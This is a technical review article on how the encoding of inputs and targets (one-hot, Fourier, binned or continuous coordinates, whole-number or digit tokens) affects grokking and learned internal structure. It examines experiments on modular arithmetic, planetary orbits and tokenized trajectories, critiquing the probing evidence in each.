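Rare updates can't be the whole cause. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses every training pair at every step, so every number gets an update each time. Its networks still memorize first when they train on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. The role of coupling is also uncertain, since Pearce and colleagues' network generalized only when they kept a product of two matrices. Both proposed causes concern how quickly a network can organize its table, so neither explains what a network without a table contains.

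### Four codes for the same sums

In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of encoding the inputs for addition modulo 113. They trained three-layer networks on 25% of the input pairs, again with a label for each possible answer.

| Code | What stands for each number | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 113 entries, one of them nonzero | Delayed generalization |
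| Text model | 128 numbers from an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors | Delayed generalization |
| Binary | Seven bits | Steady progress on unseen pairs |
| Fourier | Sines and cosines at seven frequencies | Perfect generalization as soon as it fitted the training pairs |

The difference between discrete and continuous codes doesn't explain these results. The delay remained with the text-model vectors, even though they consist of real numbers and carry general information about integers. The binary code removed the sharp delay, but it consists of bits and can encode consecutive integers very differently. For example, 63 (0111111) and 64 (1000000) differ in every position.

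The binary code probably helps because a number is a weighted sum of its bits, with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, so a network can come close to reading a + b from the bits, much as it can from raw integers. Xu and colleagues rescaled every code to length 1, which distorts this sum somewhat. As with raw integers, the advantage is limited, since the binary code did not remove the delay for multiplication.

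The Fourier code places each number on circles like those Nanda and colleagues found inside a trained transformer. Xu and colleagues chose the frequencies in advance, using the first seven prime numbers, so their network received as input sines and cosines that a network with one-hot inputs has to learn.

They also tuned the learning rate, weight decay and initial weight scale separately for each code, and kept the settings that reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs soonest. Each code was therefore tested with the best settings found for it, but the networks differed in more than their inputs. For example, the one-hot network had fifty times the weight decay of the Fourier network.

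A good code can also come from another network. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on the task, then copied its embedding table into a larger network before training that one. The larger network improved steadily on unseen pairs with almost no delay. For an eight-layer transformer, training both networks took about a fifth of the time needed to train the transformer from scratch. The copied table helped more when the small network had generalized better. This is good evidence that much of the usual delay is spent finding a suitable arrangement of the symbols. The larger network also generalized promptly while relying on structure produced by training, although that training took place in the small network.

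### Fixed points on a circle

Kam and colleagues tested how precisely an input encoding has to fit. Their networks receive each number modulo 97 as a point on a circle, written as a complex number, and must output the point for the answer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the two input points and raises it to a fixed power k, from 2 to 6.

The power determines which tasks a network can express. If u and v are the points for a and b, then the point for a + b is their product, uv. With k = 2, two hidden units are enough to produce it:

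(u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv

With k = 3, every term in the output is a multiple of u³, u²v, uv² or v³. These are the points for 3a, 2a + b, a + 2b and 3b, and no combination of them gives the point for a + b. In general, such a network can express ma + nb, for small whole numbers m and n, only when m + n equals k, no matter how many hidden units it has.

Kam and colleagues ran 39 tasks at five powers with three random starts each, training on 40% of the pairs in all 585 runs. The algebra correctly predicted the outcome of 584 runs, and the exception was a solvable task that needed longer training. Networks solved the task almost instantly in 74 runs and failed to fit even the training pairs in the other 511. A continuous code that is ideal for modular addition is therefore useless when the rest of the network can't combine its values correctly.

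They then replaced the fixed points with learned embedding tables and repeated the whole grid twice, starting once from random points on the circle and once from the original points. The networks solved 38 of the 39 tasks at every power and from every start, but took much longer than with a matching fixed code. From random points, they had solved 90% of the solvable cases by about step 3,800 at k = 2 and about step 7,900 at k = 6.

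The only task they never solved was multiplication, ab. Multiplication becomes addition when both the inputs and the answers are relabeled by their exponents. A learned table could rearrange the inputs this way, but the network must still output the ordinary circle point for ab. In the other two experiments, the answers were arbitrary labels, so relabeling them made the task no harder. The form of the output therefore matters here as well as the form of the input.

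### Whether prompt generalization means less structure

These three experiments mainly compare accuracy curves. Their few results on the networks' internals don't establish what a network still has to learn when the input encoding is well chosen.

AlquBoj and colleagues looked for periodic patterns in their embedding tables. They found clear peaks at particular frequencies for addition and multiplication, and a more diffuse spectrum for division. The diffuse spectrum is hard to interpret, because a table that arranges numbers by their exponents can look disordered when the analysis takes the numbers in their usual order. They did not apply the analysis to the raw-integer network, which has no table. That network's success suggests that it relies on the sum a + b, but whether it does is unknown.

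Xu and colleagues measured how much the tangent kernel, the network's measure of similarity between inputs, changed from one pass through the data to the next. It changed in a similar way for all four codes. If a well-matched code let a network rely on a fixed similarity measure, the kernel should have changed less with the Fourier code than with one-hot inputs. The result therefore counts against the idea that these networks generalized promptly because they stayed in the kernel regime. But it is weak evidence of interpretable structure, because it doesn't show which features appeared or whether the output depended on them.

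Kam and colleagues' learned tables provide a stronger argument. When training started from random points, 186 of the 190 solved combinations of task and power showed no delay, and accuracy on training and test pairs rose together. With b fixed, the output of such a network is a polynomial of degree at most k in the learned code for a. To solve a + b exactly, the circle point for each of the 97 values of a must therefore be a polynomial of degree six or less in that number's code. Random codes almost never satisfy this, so training must still have organized the tables. These networks learned structure without first memorizing, because their outputs are too constrained to fit the training pairs in any other way.

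The delay depends on many things besides the input code, including the amount of training data and the size of the network. Kam and colleagues trained ordinary networks on one-hot inputs and passed the signal through a narrow layer. The median delay was 15,000 steps with 16 units in that layer and 5,250 steps with 128.

Even the order of the examples can affect whether a network generalizes. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) compares two runs with the same network, optimizer settings and training data, which covered about 0.3% of the possible pairs. With the examples in a structured order, the network began to generalize in the first pass through the data. With them in random order, it memorized them all and showed no generalization within 5,000 passes. Both runs used the same input encoding, so the encoding can't explain the difference.

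### The same features with and without a delay

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that generalize promptly learn different features from networks that grok. They kept the data, network design and input code fixed and changed only the scale of the initial weights. Large initial weights produced grokking, and smaller ones produced ordinary training, in which accuracy on unseen examples rises soon after accuracy on the training examples.

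Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113 with one-hot inputs, among other tasks. In both kinds of training, most hidden units ended up with the sine and cosine of a single frequency. They scored how concentrated each unit's weights were, on a scale where an even split between one sine and one cosine gives 0.5. The average was 0.43 for the networks that grokked and 0.53 for the others, so the networks that learned without the delay had no less periodic structure.

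In their other task, the network receives a 16 × 16 grid of numbers from the Ising model, a simple physical model of a magnet. Each cell holds a spin of +1 or −1. The network has to decide whether the grid comes from an ordered phase, in which neighboring spins tend to match, or from a disordered one. In both kinds of training, every unit in the last hidden layer rose or fell almost perfectly in step with the grid's energy, which increases with the number of neighboring spins that differ.

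A linear readout of the grid cannot recover the energy. Flipping every spin changes the sign of every input but leaves the energy the same, and a linear readout that always gives both grids the same value must ignore the inputs. The network had therefore computed the energy through nonlinear steps, whether or not generalization was delayed.

This comes close to refuting the claim that numerical inputs remove the need for interpretable structure. But the evidence is a correlation, and Manning-Coe and colleagues did not change the represented energy to see whether the network's decision changed. The spins also take only two values, so the task doesn't test smoothly varying inputs. The choice of training data mattered too. Manning-Coe and colleagues deliberately included ordered grids that a simple sum of the spins would misclassify. Without such grids, a network could have relied more on the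 sum, which is directly readable.

The "encodings" in the paper's subtitle are ways of storing features in a network's weights, and these did differ. In ordinary training on modular addition, smaller initial weights produced networks that Manning-Coe and colleagues could compress further. With stronger weight decay, they could delete 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. But in that extreme setting the concentration score fell by almost a factor of ten, so the single-frequency pattern was breaking down. A network that generalizes promptly can therefore be less readable, but the input was one-hot throughout, so the training settings caused the difference here.

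### Delays with numerical inputs

Several networks with numerical inputs also grok, so grokking does not require discrete symbols. These examples differ in what they show about the structure the networks learn.

The simplest example is ridge regression, which fits a linear function while penalizing large weights (weight decay). Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove in *To Grok Grokking* that delayed generalization can occur in this model. When it has more weights than training examples, it can fit the examples quickly and still predict badly. Some combinations of weights don't affect the training error, so only weight decay removes their random initial values, which may take a long time. The right training settings eliminate the delay. A linear model has no hidden layer in which to build a representation, so a delay by itself is not evidence that a model is building one.

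*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes Kumar and colleagues' polynomial regression (2023), in which a two-layer network learns a polynomial by plain gradient descent. The network starts in the kernel regime and later learns features. Although both the inputs and the target are numerical, it can fit its training data long before it generalizes. The delay depends on how slowly the features change, which Kumar and colleagues controlled by scaling the network's output, and on how well the initial kernel matches the target.

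Chou and colleagues dispute part of this account, arguing that networks improve their representations throughout the delay, but more slowly than the final layer adapts to the training examples. To measure this, they projected the last hidden layer's activations onto random subspaces and found the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear classifier could usually still separate the answers. This number falls as the representation improves. Across modular addition and two other algorithmic tasks, roughly 5% to 50% of its total fall on test examples came before test accuracy started to rise.

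#### Noisy XOR clusters

Xu and colleagues' work on copied embeddings includes a task where both the delay and the learned features are easy to see. Each input is a list of 80,000 numbers. The first two are each +1 or −1, the rest are noise of +0.05 or −0.05, and the label is the product of the first two. This is a version of XOR, the logical operation that checks whether two values differ.

A two-layer network with 2,048 hidden units fitted 400 training examples by the fifth pass through the data, but began to generalize only around the 80th. Each example contains so many noise values that the network can distinguish the training examples without using the rule. The two informative numbers can be read directly from the input, but their product cannot, because flipping both signs leaves it unchanged, as with the energy of the spin grid.

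Xu and colleagues then trained a network with only three hidden units. Its weights concentrated on the two informative numbers, and each unit responded to one of the four combinations of their signs. The network reached about 75% accuracy, the most that three such units can achieve. When they used these three units as the input layer of a large network, it could generalize almost perfectly after a single training step. They prove this under conditions on the noise, the initial weights and the step size, and note that the step is outside the kernel regime.

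In this case, a network with numerical inputs learns features that a person can read from its weights, and passing those features on removes the delay. But the task strongly favors feature learning, because the network must pick two numbers out of 80,000 and combine them. A task whose answer varied smoothly with all its inputs would favor feature learning much less.

#### Handwritten digits

The best-known example with images is less convincing. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, with each pixel's brightness given as a number. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made a network grok on it by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images.

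Chou and colleagues re-examined this case. The network's final test accuracy was about 80%, but they report nearly 98% on the same task for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. They also trained linear probes on the network's last hidden layer to see how well it separated the digits. The probes were getting worse before the late rise in test accuracy, so training was damaging the representation. When they removed the enlarged weights and the small training set, the delay and the signs of damage both disappeared. They conclude that the training recipe caused the delay.

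This removes one piece of evidence that networks with pixel inputs naturally learn useful structure after a long delay, but it doesn't show that they learn no structure from pixels. Manning-Coe and colleagues also enlarged the initial weights to produce grokking on the spin grids, so that delay may be partly artificial too. They found that the representation of energy didn't improve while test accuracy was flat, unlike the periodic pattern in modular addition. But the networks they trained without enlarged weights also represented the energy, and that result doesn't depend on how the delay arose.

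In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) compared modular addition with MNIST using a different tool, persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points. The method connects every pair of points closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. If the points form a circle, a loop appears once neighbors are connected and lasts until the distance is large enough to connect points across the middle. A loop is more prominent if it lasts over a wider range of distances.

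For addition modulo 197, the most prominent loop in a transformer's embedding table scored about 0.08 while the network was memorizing and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as it generalized. Tang and colleagues found similar increases with other prime moduli and in networks without attention. When they shuffled 20% or more of the training labels, the transformer no longer generalized within the training time, and the link between loops and accuracy mostly disappeared. The loop does not necessarily change before accuracy does, since test accuracy in the transformers changed about 1,000 steps before the corresponding changes in shape.

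On MNIST, the score of the most prominent loop in the first hidden layer rose slowly and noisily, with no sharp change, and no single loop came to dominate. The combined score of all the loops peaked early and then declined. These results are not evidence that numerical inputs lead to less structure. The MNIST experiments followed Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's setup, so the training recipe could have affected the result. Handwritten digits also have no natural cyclic order, so a network could represent them in an organized way without forming a large loop. Researchers know from the mathematics of modular addition to look for a circle, but they have no comparable guide for handwritten digits.

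## Planetary orbits with tokenized and with continuous coordinates

Unlike handwritten digits, planetary motion has two well-understood descriptions that a network might learn. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls the planet toward the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Either is enough to predict where a planet goes next, so a network that predicts orbits accurately might represent ellipses, forces or neither.

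### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received positions at regular intervals as tokens, with 7,000 bins per coordinate, and predicted the next position. On systems it had not seen, its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, where the network used its own earlier predictions as input, its error was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

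Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network relied on the quantities in Newton's mechanics: masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small set of new labels, and examined how it generalized. A network that already organizes orbits by Newton's quantities should quickly learn a simple function of them and give similar answers for orbits in similar states. They call this test an inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, which reads a network's activations, it changes the network's weights.

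The general version of the test used 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Each dataset's labels came from a different linear function of Newton's quantities, and a fresh copy of the network was fine-tuned on each dataset. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

A second version used the force itself. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems with one planet each. To find out what law its predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is

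F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For five samples of systems, the search returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all.

The labels did contain enough information to find the law. Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar labeled examples, and the search then recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

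### The map in the embedding table

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues attribute part of this failure to the bins. They argue that the network can't compute the distance between planet and star, which Newton's law requires, unless it learns which bins are neighbors.

To see how well the network had learned this, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embedding table of the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The probe recovered position with an R² of about 0.86 on each axis. When they plotted a circular orbit using the recovered positions, the circle broke up into four clouds, one for each quadrant, and lost most of the detail within each quadrant.

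Because the bins cover 100 astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the sun), an R² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of about 11 units, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun. The network predicts positions far more precisely than that, so its later layers can't be relying on this linear map alone to get positions from the embedding vectors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network could store the map nonlinearly, but they still call the poor linear map a "deal breaker" for learning the force law. The probe's score supports the weaker conclusion that training did not arrange the symbols in an order that is easy to read.

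The network also uses this table for its output, scoring each candidate for the next position by comparing its activations with that candidate's vector. The table's arrangement therefore reflects the prediction task as well as the input encoding, and a probe of the table can't separate their effects.

#### How the map depends on bins and data

Liu and colleagues studied when a better map forms by training small transformers on a simpler task, continuing a sine wave. Each wave had 100 points between −1 and 1, and they cut this range into V bins. D is the total number of training tokens, or 100 times the number of waves. They varied V from 64 to 1,024 and D from 6,400 to 102,400, kept the embedding vectors at 32 numbers each, and fitted this formula to the results:

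1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

The left side is the share of the variance in position that the linear probe does not explain. With 256 bins and 25,600 training tokens, the formula gives 0.007, or an R² of 0.993. With 1,024 bins and the same data, it gives about 0.045, over six times as much. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Since the two exponents are similar, the quality of the map depends mainly on how often the average bin appears in training.

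The probe is slightly biased toward small vocabularies. With 32 adjustable weights, it can match about half the variance in 64 positions even if the vectors are random, and Liu and colleagues do not describe testing it on held-out bins. But this bias could change the share of variance the probe misses by only about a factor of two between 64 and 1,024 bins, while under the fitted formula that share changes by a factor of 40.

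The formula does not extend to the planetary network. That network used 7,000 bins and 20 billion training tokens, for which the formula predicts that the probe would miss about one part in ten million of the variance, but the probe missed 14%. Liu and colleagues saw a sign of this in their larger sine-wave runs, where the improvement from more data with 7,000 bins had slowed markedly by 100 million tokens.

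Longer embedding vectors did not help either. In the small runs, the map stopped improving noticeably once the vectors had about eight numbers. Using only 128 bins helped a lot, but coarse bins limit how precisely a network can predict. If 128 bins covered the full planetary range, each would be 0.78 astronomical units wide, and the Earth's orbit would span about three of them.

### Giving the coordinates as numbers

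Liu and colleagues avoided this trade-off by giving the network x and y as real numbers and training it to predict the next x and y in the same form, with squared error as the loss. The input then already contains the spatial map, so the network doesn't have to learn it. They trained these networks on simplified orbits, in which a single planet moves around a star fixed at the origin. Every star had the same mass, and the time between positions was the same in every orbit.

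At first, when Liu and colleagues gave a continuous network 50 positions and had it generate the next 50, the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The network uses each prediction as input for the next one, so after a small error the next prediction starts from the wrong place, and the errors grow. Bins give some protection, because every prediction has to be one of a fixed set of positions, and choosing one can remove a small error.

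Adding noise during training largely kept errors from building up. Liu and colleagues shifted each input position by a small random amount but kept the true next position as the target, so the network learned to continue an orbit correctly from a slightly wrong history. The orbits had average radii between 0.5 and 2, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. With less noise, errors still built up, and with more, the network could not follow the orbit.

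They then compared the two encodings by the average distance between the generated and true positions over 50 steps. The continuous networks had the smaller error for every amount of training data when each encoding used its best setting, which was the noise level for the continuous networks and the number of bins for the tokenized ones. Without noise, the continuous networks did worse than the best tokenized networks when there was a lot of training data. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues, who tried both kinds of coordinates on a very large dataset, reported that binned coordinates worked better.

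The comparison is somewhat uneven because Liu and colleagues tuned the noise only for the continuous networks, and training on perturbed positions might also help a tokenized network. The researchers also changed the input, the output and the loss together, so the smaller error may not be due to the input encoding alone.

### Forces with a short context and ellipses with a long one

Liu and colleagues probed these networks for both forces and ellipses, and varied the context length (the number of past positions the network receives). If continuous coordinates removed the need for any internal structure, the probes should find little beyond the positions themselves.

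Two positions are enough for a prediction based on force. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

where the acceleration is the star's pull on each unit of the planet's mass. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, a time step of 0.2, and units in which the pull at distance 1 is 1. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull moves it toward the star by 0.2² × 1, or 0.04, which puts it at (0.980, 0.199). That agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

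With 100 past positions, the network can instead work out which ellipse the planet has been following and continue along it, without calculating a force.

Liu and colleagues trained linear probes for the strength of the force and its two components. For the ellipse, they probed for half the length of each axis and for the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the star toward the closest point of the orbit and is longer for more elongated orbits. For each quantity, they took the highest R² across layers.

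| Past positions the network receives | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

As the context grew through intermediate lengths, the force scores fell steadily and the ellipse scores rose. Networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately, so the network with the most readable force was not the best predictor.

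These results fit the weak form of the claim about continuous inputs but count against the strong form, because neither the force nor the shape of the ellipse is a linear function of the coordinates. For example, the pull on a planet at (2, 0) is a quarter of the pull at (1, 0). A network with continuous inputs can therefore still develop quantities that can't be read directly from the input. Every row of the table used the same encoding, so the differences between rows come from the amount of history.

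The probes measure how easily a linear model can read each quantity from the network, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the network lacks it. In these simplified orbits, the latest position is enough to calculate the force, and two positions are enough to determine the ellipse. Both kinds of network therefore have the information they need for both quantities.

It is also unclear how much of this readability comes from training. Even an untrained network transforms its inputs nonlinearly, which can make new quantities readable, and Liu and colleagues report no scores for untrained networks. Comparing context lengths doesn't answer the question, because context length also affects what could be read from an untrained network. For instance, an average of 100 positions already contains some information about the shape of the orbit.

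The force was also easier to represent than in the original experiment by Vafa and colleagues. Every star had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original, the star's mass varied, and a network would have had to infer it from the motion.

### Force in the tokenized network

Liu and colleagues tried to explain why the force was missing from the tokenized network, but Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question whether it was missing. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, they repeat the planetary experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the structure it was meant to detect.

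As an alternative, they left the trained network unchanged and fit only a linear probe to its activations. They tested several methods of predicting the force, using 50 sets of orbits with parameters outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on a late layer of the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
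| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The first two rows suggest that the network had made the force much easier to read than it was in the inputs. Internò and colleagues also found that speed and distance from the star were harder to read from the network's activations after fine-tuning than before, while mass was not. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

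This is good evidence that the tokenized network contained some usable information about force, but not that it had learned Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 leaves at least 17% of the variance unexplained. When Internò and colleagues tested the probe on our solar system, its correlation for Venus fell to about 0.4. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions returned a formula with a 1/r² term, but also a sine term that is not in Newton's law.

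The probe and the fine-tuning test also measure different things. Internò and colleagues trained their probe on 10,000 labeled orbits, so their result shows what can be extracted when labels are plentiful. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what the network relies on when labels are scarce, and had warned that a network may contain many readable quantities without using them. Both findings can be right, because the network may have encoded an approximate force in its activations without using it to learn a new task.

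The result counts against the claim in Liu and colleagues' conference abstract that smoothness is "required for any world model to be learned". The tokenized network seems to have had a world model if that only requires a roughly readable force. The claim might still hold if a world model requires an accurate force law, but no one has shown that the claim holds in that case. The force and ellipse probes in *From Kepler to Newton* were run only on the continuous networks, so they don't show what a tokenized network with a context of two positions would learn.

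For the same reason, it is uncertain whether the original network had learned ellipses. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), a commentary on the paper, Ziming Liu says that it had, but the evidence comes from networks with continuous coordinates. Liu makes a broader and more convincing point that when a network only has to predict one kind of motion, several internal models may work equally well, and nothing in the task favors Newton's. Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where continuing a geometric curve fails but calculating forces still works.

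Changing the training task can also help when the tokens stay the same. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the 7,000 bins and next-token prediction but also trained the network to report the planet's angular momentum, a measure of its motion around the star that stays constant along an orbit. The orbits it generated became more accurate, even though it did not use the reported value to generate them. Adding a small module that calculates distances and relative motion between bodies brought a further improvement in networks that predicted a planet's movement relative to its star. These results show that discrete inputs do not determine how well a network learns the motion, though they don't show what changed inside the networks.

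### Whether predictions depend on the probed quantities

None of the experiments with force and ellipse probes tested whether the network's predictions depend on what the probe found. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) ran such a test on other networks that predict physical systems from numerical inputs.

Liao and Cao first used a linear probe to find the direction in a network's activations that best matched a conserved quantity, such as energy, which stays constant as the system moves. They then took two states of the system, replaced the first state's value along that direction with the second's, and let the network finish its prediction. They measured the effect with a correlation, where 1 means the prediction follows the swapped value and 0 means it doesn't.

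| System | Conserved quantity | Probe R² | Correlation after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Body pulled toward a center | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The probes could read these quantities, but swapping them had no systematic effect on the predicted next state. For the pendulum, the swap changed the prediction no more than a swap along a random direction did. Liao and Cao found the same lack of effect in a transformer that received a window of past states instead of a single state.

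We should expect this if the network receives the full state as input. The current position and velocity already determine the next state, so predicting it doesn't require calculating the energy. But as Liao and Cao acknowledge, one swap can't rule out that the network uses the energy, because the network may store several copies and the swap changes only one.

They also trained a new output layer to report the conserved quantity from the same activations. The swap then had a strong effect, with correlations of 0.97 for the pendulum and 1.00 for angular momentum. They conclude that a network's use of a quantity depends on its training objective. But an output layer trained to read energy will naturally respond when someone changes the energy direction. The result shows that the swap works, but it provides little evidence of how the original network would have developed under a different objective.

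The findings cast the most doubt on the ellipse scores. The axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector are conserved quantities too, and when the star's mass is fixed, an orbit's energy determines the length of its long axis. An R² of 0.998 is therefore possible even if the network never uses the ellipse to make its predictions. However, networks trained on noisy positions have a reason to use the whole orbit. Liao and Cao's networks had no such reason, so the result from them may not apply to networks trained with noise.

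The force is different because it changes along most orbits and the next position depends on it directly. We can therefore predict what a swap should do in the network with a context of two positions. In the circular orbit described earlier, replacing a pull of 1 with a pull of 0.25 should move the predicted next position from (0.980, 0.199) to (1.010, 0.199). If it did, the network would meet both conditions for learned structure, and the strong form of the claim would fail as a general rule.

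## Whether the input encoding or the output target shapes internal structure

Liu and colleagues changed the target along with the inputs, so even if a swap showed that an orbit network relied on the force, it would not show that the continuous inputs were the reason. Many comparisons of tokens and numbers have this confound, since designers usually use the same kind of encoding for a network's inputs and outputs.

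### Choosing a class or predicting a value

A network with a class target gives every possible answer a probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a planet's next x-coordinate falls in bin 3,990 of 7,000, and the network gives that bin a probability of 60%. The loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the other 40% goes to the next bin or to one on the far side of the solar system.

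A network with a value target outputs a number, and its squared error depends on how far that number is from the correct answer. The error is about 0.0002 for a prediction one bin away and more than 3,000 for one at the far edge of the range. The value target therefore carries information about which answers are close together, much as a scalar input carries information about which inputs are close together. A network with both a scalar input and a value target gets information about closeness from each.

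A network trained on a class target can still represent numbers in order along a straight line. Suppose the last layer holds a single number x, and the network has to choose among the classes 1 to 5. If class c gets the score cx − c²/2, the class nearest to x always scores highest. At x = 3, for example, the five scores are 2.5, 4, 4.5, 4 and 2.5. But cross-entropy penalizes probability on a neighboring wrong class as much as probability on a distant one. Only experiments can show how much this matters in practice.

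### Whole numbers and digits

Language models normally use the same tokens for input and output. Llama 3 treats 347 as a single token, while Qwen 2 splits it into three digits. If the two models represent numbers differently internally, either the input encoding or the output target could be the cause.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, varied the input and output formats separately in small transformers trained on sums up to 999. Each network received its numbers either whole or as digits, and wrote its answer either whole or as digits. Digits came in reverse order, so a network writing 578 produced 8, then 7, then 5, and never needed a later digit of the answer to work out the current one.

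They then fitted linear probes to the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer begins, to find out which digits of the answer the network already represented.

| Input | Output | Accuracy of the probed networks | Answer digits the probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | Units |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | Units |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | Units, tens and hundreds |
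| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | Units, tens and hundreds |

In networks that output one digit at a time, the probes for the tens digit scored 0.11 and 0.12, close to the 0.10 expected from guessing. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to training, which does not reward these networks for having computed the tens digit at the equals sign. A network that outputs 578 as a single token needs all three digits at that point.

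This is good evidence that the target can change a network's internal representation while the input stays the same. But it mostly concerns when the network computes something, since a network with digit outputs still has to work out the tens digit and can do so one step later.

The probes also tested only for digits of the answer, so they were much better suited to detecting effects of the output than of the input. A network with digit inputs receives the 7 in 347 directly, while a network that receives 347 as one token has to learn that the number ends in 7 before it can get the units digit right in new sums. The input encoding should therefore affect how the two networks represent the numbers being added, but the probes did not test this.

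The input encoding did affect other results. Among the probed networks with whole-number outputs, accuracy was 98.9% with digit inputs and 85.3% with whole-number inputs. The representations also differed when Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits in their usual order, which requires a network to compute whether the tens will carry before it writes the hundreds digit. Probes at the equals sign read the tens digit with an accuracy of 0.29 for digit inputs and 0.69 for whole-number inputs. Carrying explains why both scores were above chance, but it doesn't explain the gap between them. Neither does the output target, because both networks wrote their answers as digits.

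All four kinds of network received tokens as input and used tokens and cross-entropy at the output, so the experiment did not directly test real-valued inputs or targets.

### Replacing the output head

Raju (2026) tested a real-valued target in *The Geometric Alignment Tax*. Raju argues that cutting continuous data into tokens distorts the geometry of a network's representations, and that adding more tokens can't realistically fix this.

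The best-controlled evidence comes from small networks that Raju trained to continue simulated trajectories. Some trajectories came from the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions loop around two centers without ever repeating. The architectures were a transformer, a state-space model (which updates a running summary as it moves along a sequence), and a hybrid of attention and long convolutions. All the networks received values divided into 256 bins.

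To measure distortion, Raju altered a small share of the positions in each test sequence and compared the network's vectors for the original and altered sequences. The Procrustes method rotates and rescales one set of vectors to match the other as closely as possible, then scores the remaining mismatch. A score of 0 means the two sets have the same shape.

Raju then replaced the output head, the final layer that chose among 256 bins, with one that predicted a single number under squared error.

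| Network | Positions altered | Distortion with a class target | Distortion with a value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1% | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Transformer | 10% | 0.316 | 0.111 |
| Hybrid | 1% | 0.072 | 0.0085 |
| Hybrid | 10% | 0.233 | 0.027 |

The inputs stayed binned throughout, so the improvement comes from the output side. Raju acknowledges this in the main text, but concludes in the appendix that the experiments rule out the output head and the loss function, "leaving tokenization as the dominant causal factor". Yet this experiment changed both the head and the loss. It also made the value target more precise by using the original number rather than the bin, which could account for some of the improvement.

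A value target might reduce distortion by leading the network to learn similar vectors for neighboring input bins. Training may have this effect if neighboring bins lead to nearly the same answer and the loss is smaller for closer predictions. A small disturbance that moves a value into the next bin would then have little effect. Probing the embedding tables of both networks would test this, but Raju reports no such measurement.

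It is also unclear how much harm the distortion did. All three architectures, trained with class targets, reproduced to within 3% the rate at which nearby Lorenz trajectories separate. Whether tokens damaged the state-space model's geometry depends on the measure. The model had the worst Procrustes score, 0.157, but at low noise it scored above 0.99 out of 1 on another of Raju's measures, which checks whether the distances between pairs of sequences keep their rank order.

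### More codes and more distortion

Raju tested whether bins cause distortion by being too coarse, using learned codebooks in the transformer. These codebooks group similar values and give each group a token. Distortion rose from 0.073 with 64 codes to 0.100 with 512 and 0.105 with 1,024, even though the larger codebooks reproduced the data far more accurately. Raju attributes this to finer groups having more boundaries between them, which makes the same small disturbance more likely to change the token.

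The paper also reports that distortion is proportional to 1/log K, where K is the number of codes, with an R² of 0.98. It concludes that a network would need exponentially more codes to approach the performance of a continuous output. But the measurements contradict the claimed proportionality, because 1/log K falls by 40% between 64 and 1,024 codes while the reported distortion rises by 44%.

The appendices don't list the results of the whole sweep, but the three values above suggest what happened. They lie almost exactly on the curve

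distortion = 0.153 − 0.48/log₂K

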